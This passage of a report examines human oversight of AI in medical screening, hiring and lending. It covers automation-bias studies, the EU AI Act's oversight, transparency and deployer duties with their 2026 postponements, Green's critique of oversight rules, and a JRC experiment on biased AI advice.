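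MASAI does not resolve this objection, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and had no group read by AI alone. But its data suggest that this version of the program was not ready to work alone. In the first 40,000 women, 85% of the cancers found were in examinations with a score of 10, but recalling everyone with that score would have more than tripled the number of recalls. Recalling only the top-risk group would have found little more than half of the cancers.

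### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

A hospital could also use the AI alone for some patients and a radiologist for others. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) fully analyzes the experiment with 227 radiologists mentioned earlier, in which an AI's help with chest X-rays brought no average gain. The advice helped when the AI was confident and did harm when the AI was uncertain. The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

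A radiologist whose only error was giving the AI too little weight would still gain something from its advice, so that error cannot explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also made a second error, treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence from their own reading although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would also multiply the odds by three. Counting the prediction as new evidence gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

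The error can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. A prediction of 30% is high for a disease that affects 5% of patients, but it should make a radiologist who has just seen what looks like an obvious case less certain that the patient has the disease. A radiologist who ignores the overlap becomes more certain instead.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, depending on the AI's prediction and the cost of missing a disease. For cloudy patches in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI's advice. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence correctly, it would be worth having them work with the AI on many more cases.

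This experiment used an older AI, from 2019, and measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five specialists. But *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking. People made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit.

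*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that if people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's, the AI does better alone once it is good enough. If people combined the two sources perfectly, they would always add something. The argument for removing people therefore depends partly on an error that training or a better interface might correct, though nobody has yet shown how to correct it reliably.

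Recent mammography results make partial automation more plausible. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers found over 39 months of follow-up, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%). The comparison used old mammograms and a single human reader, whereas British screening uses more than one.

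A trial of 31,301 women in Spain, summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, let the AI alone declare low-risk examinations normal. Radiologists also read all the examinations in the standard way, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AI method cut the reading workload by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers, but also recalled about 14% more women. The trial is direct evidence that a person need not read every mammogram.

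### Unfamiliar cases, accountability and shared errors

Defenders of human readers reply that average accuracy is a poor guide to cases unlike those the AI learned from. A radiologist may know of an operation or a symptom that explains an odd image, and such background information helped in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. This advantage will shrink if hospitals give newer models the same records.

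Conditions can also change for a whole clinic. When researchers ran Google's program at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care, the cases differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the program recommended a recall. This is a strong reason to have people monitor the system but a weaker reason to have them read every image, because a weekly count of the women it flags might reveal such a shift sooner than any individual radiologist would.

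Accountability is a separate reason to keep a radiologist in the workflow. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the final decision to the radiologist satisfies established legal requirements, while the legal and ethical position of an AI that reads alone is uncertain. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that people who feel accountable for their own decisions show less automation bias. But a radiologist who is accountable can still overlook something because of the AI. The readers in Taib's study were experienced, and the AI's mistakes still misled them. A hospital that designs such a workflow should share the blame for the predictable errors that result.

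The best argument for keeping people in the workflow is that every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If a program tends to miss one kind of cancer, it will do so in every clinic that uses it, and running a second copy does not help. A radiologist's blind spot affects only the women whose mammograms that radiologist reads, and a colleague may catch the mistake. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 without AI), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that found no sign that AI gives these cancers low scores. But if it were real, it would recur wherever hospitals used the program in the same way.

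Radiologists also tend to miss the same cancers as each other. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader added only 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. People and AI seem to have less overlap in their errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because their errors tended to cancel out.

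Errors can cancel out in this way only if people form their own judgement. Taib's readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when they worked alone, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw its output. A screening programme that keeps radiologists to catch cancers the AI misses should therefore have one of them decide before seeing the AI's score, at least for a random sample of women that includes some with low scores.

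## The European Union's human oversight rules

The Swedish researchers left every final decision to a radiologist, which they noted satisfied established legal requirements. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, goes further and lists what the person in that position must be able to do. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Some duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital.

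### What an overseer must be able to do

The main rule on oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text that includes amendments made in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. They must also supply the system so that its overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

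Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour. This is probably the hardest of the five requirements to meet. Research on rare targets suggests that even when a provider informs people well about a system's limits, they may still miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases.

They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the wording does not require that they be able to resist it. A provider could claim to have met this duty by adding a paragraph about automation bias to its training material, although the Berlin experiments suggest that such a warning is unlikely to have much effect.

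Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. Jabbour's heatmaps, one such tool, did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model.

The remaining two abilities concern control. An overseer must be able to ignore, override or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A stop button matters a great deal for a surgical robot or an AI agent that acts over several minutes. Both abilities are necessary, but they help only if the overseer notices that something is wrong.

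Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the article's only instruction on how to organise the checking. Two people who have both seen the system's suggested match may still make the same mistake, so the check would be stronger if each judged the images before seeing it. The rule does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where European or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

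### Instructions, training and authority

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article therefore does not require every system to explain each answer.

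The accuracy figure covers only the AI and not the people who work with it. Like the benchmark score in Qazi's second trial, it does little to help an overseer judge a particular case. A system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, but the article does not mention the live display of confidence that the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must cover the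 oversight measures.

The article doesn't define "support" or "competence". "Support" could mean enough time to check each case, and "competence" could mean the ability to do the task unaided, but companies may read both words narrowly. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked to document their human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. Such a chart shows who is responsible, but it doesn't show whether that person can catch an error.

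Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support" its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The European Parliament and Council made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on the grounds that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

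This change probably reduces safety less than it might seem to, since AI courses have not stopped physicians from following bad AI advice. The separate duty to train the overseers of high-risk systems remains. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to meet the literacy duty, and these could include exercises in which staff encounter real mistakes made by the AI.

### Required, implied and absent remedies

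| Remedy | Position in Articles 4, 13, 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Practice without the AI | Absent, unless "necessary competence" includes keeping up the skill |
| Training on the machine's errors | Training is required, but not practice in catching errors |
| Explanations | Required only in part, "where applicable" |
| Live transparency | Implied by the duty to make monitoring possible |
| Keeping people active in the decision | Absent, apart from the two-person check on biometric matches |
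| Joint testing | Implied by "effectively", but not required |

The articles deal mainly with understanding and control. They contain little about keeping an overseer attentive and almost nothing about preserving skill, the same gap as in the Society's guardrails. A hospital could comply for years after installing an AI system while its doctors slowly lose the ability to work without it.

The missing remedies could still become binding through the instructions for use. Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe them, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. The provider of a mammography program could therefore require radiologists to read one examination in twenty before seeing the AI's score. Providers have little commercial reason to add such a requirement, because it would make the product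 slower to use and remind customers that the product can fail.

The argument that Article 14 implicitly requires joint testing is stronger. A provider probably cannot know that people can "effectively" oversee a system without watching some of them try. But a company could also argue that a clear screen, a good manual and an override button are enough. No court has had to decide the question, because the duty does not apply yet.

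### The position in December 2026

Of these four articles, only Article 4 is in force. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

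Standards matter because Article 14 is general. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies have written at the Commission's request and the EU has officially published. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, but had not finished the others.

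In practice, the people who write the standards may decide whether overseeing AI "effectively" requires a joint test or a checklist. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about their work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Some systems will remain exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The Commission can also exempt medical devices and some other products from parts of the Act where product law already has similar requirements (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Aviation has its own legislation, and the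 Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world, including the first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can get around such a restriction by having someone approve each decision without looking at it. Fourteen texts stressed that people must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

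Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges override algorithms that assess defendants, they often detain people whom the algorithm recommended for release, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants. Letting people override an algorithm therefore does not ensure that they override the right decisions. Green also argues that explanations and training do not solve the problem, citing some of the research by Bansal, Parasuraman and their colleagues.

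A further objection is that an oversight rule can make matters worse by making a poor system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the program. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the program if it may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

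Oversight rules can also shift blame to the person with the least power. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have been more careful, but the department's leaders had chosen to rely on such a system.

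Many experiments strongly support part of Green's first objection by showing that people miss a large share of an algorithm's errors. But people do catch some, and Green mentions a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a program's mistakes. Whether oversight is worth having depends on the task, the system and the people, so there is good reason to test it in each case.

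### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes such a test. A public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. People should decide alone where a decision needs a lot of human discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, while the algorithm can do most of the decision-making where little discretion is needed and it is reliable. In cases between these two, people should keep deciding alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

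The agency would first run laboratory experiments with ordinary people, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal obvious problems, and then test the professionals who will use the system. It could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could oversee the algorithm as expected. Until an agency has such evidence, Green would assume that its oversight does not work. The agency would also have to publish its case, win approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

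When Green wrote, none of the 41 policies required testing people together with the algorithm before adopting it. The four articles of the final AI Act do not require it either. In its 2026 appeal to the US Congress, the Society asks for something similar in safety-critical work.

Such a test has the same limits as other laboratory joint tests, and it cannot predict whether people will lose a skill later. Public approval suits a city council better than a private bank, where a regulator would have to judge the evidence. Even so, a company would learn more about its oversight from a provisional result with thirty recruiters than from an organisational chart.

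### Recruiters and bankers with a biased AI

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has shown that such a test is feasible. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at adding or repaid more.

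One group of 460 people decided without AI advice. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

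Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians. People were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

These overseers had much of what Article 14 calls for. They knew about the system's main flaw, could see the reasons for its grades and were free to reject its advice. The bias still affected their choices, but they had no special training and were paid for picking good performers, not for being fair. Following either AI completely would have earned most of them more than their own choices did, so some may have accepted the generic AI's bias to get a better result. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

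Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Automation bias in its usual sense therefore does not explain the result, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people were mostly reluctant to take the AI's advice. But a weak influence can add up if it is always in the same direction. Suppose it changes the outcome in 5 of every 100 choices between a man and a woman, each time in the man's favour. Over 1,000 such choices, 50 women would lose a job to a man, and an overseer who looked at one pair at a time would see nothing unusual.

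Accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem either. In the hiring task, the generic AI was 91% accurate and the fair one 85%, so a buyer comparing the figures that Article 13 requires would have preferred the generic AI, which discriminated. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate data on which to check them.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) say in their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, that Article 14 still needs to be turned into practical steps. They want guidance on when to override an AI, and organisations to monitor decision outcomes for bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that people should see data on their own performance and possible biases. It also suggests testing oversight in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI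 systems under a regulator's supervision. Every EU country should have at least one sandbox by August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties begin.

### Too weak or too heavy

Article 14 is easier to defend than most of the policies Green reviewed. It applies to risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so a provider cannot substitute human oversight for a sound system. Article 26 also requires the organisation to give overseers training, authority and support, which should make it harder to put all the blame on the overseers. The Act has to use general terms because it covers both exam marking and surgery. If it had required heatmaps for every system in 2024, companies would now be paying for a remedy that has shown little benefit.

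McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person in the loop needs a real job, and that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. The saving is plausible where one missed error is expensive, but it depends on the overseer catching errors. An employer who has never measured how often that happens does not know whether its spending on oversight achieves anything.

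Many companies and some lawyers complain, by contrast, that the duties are too heavy. Raposo (2026) says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay. According to the amending regulation itself, compliance was a heavier burden than expected, mainly because the standards and authorities were late.

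Under the EU's rules, a small company may have to write instructions, keep logs, appoint overseers and document their training, and still not know whether those overseers would notice a wrong answer. Adding a joint test of the overseers and the AI would increase the burden, especially if every update required a new one. Regulators could instead accept a good result in a joint test as evidence that the oversight is effective, and require less paperwork. The provider could run the test once for each major version and share the results with all its customers, so that a small clinic would only have to check that its staff and patients were similar to those in the test.
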